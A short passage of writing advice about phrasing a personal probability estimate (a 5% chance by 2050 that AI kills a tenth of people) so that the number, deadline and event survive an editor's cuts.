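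She should also expect them to cut most of the rest, since the new version is about ten times as long as the old one. That is why "my best guess" is in the same clause as the number, not in the final sentence about models. If an editor has room for only a few words, "her best guess is 5% by 2050" would keep the number, the deadline and a hint of the basis, but lose the event. She might do better to say "5% by 2050 that AI kills a tenth of us" and let the editor cut something else.
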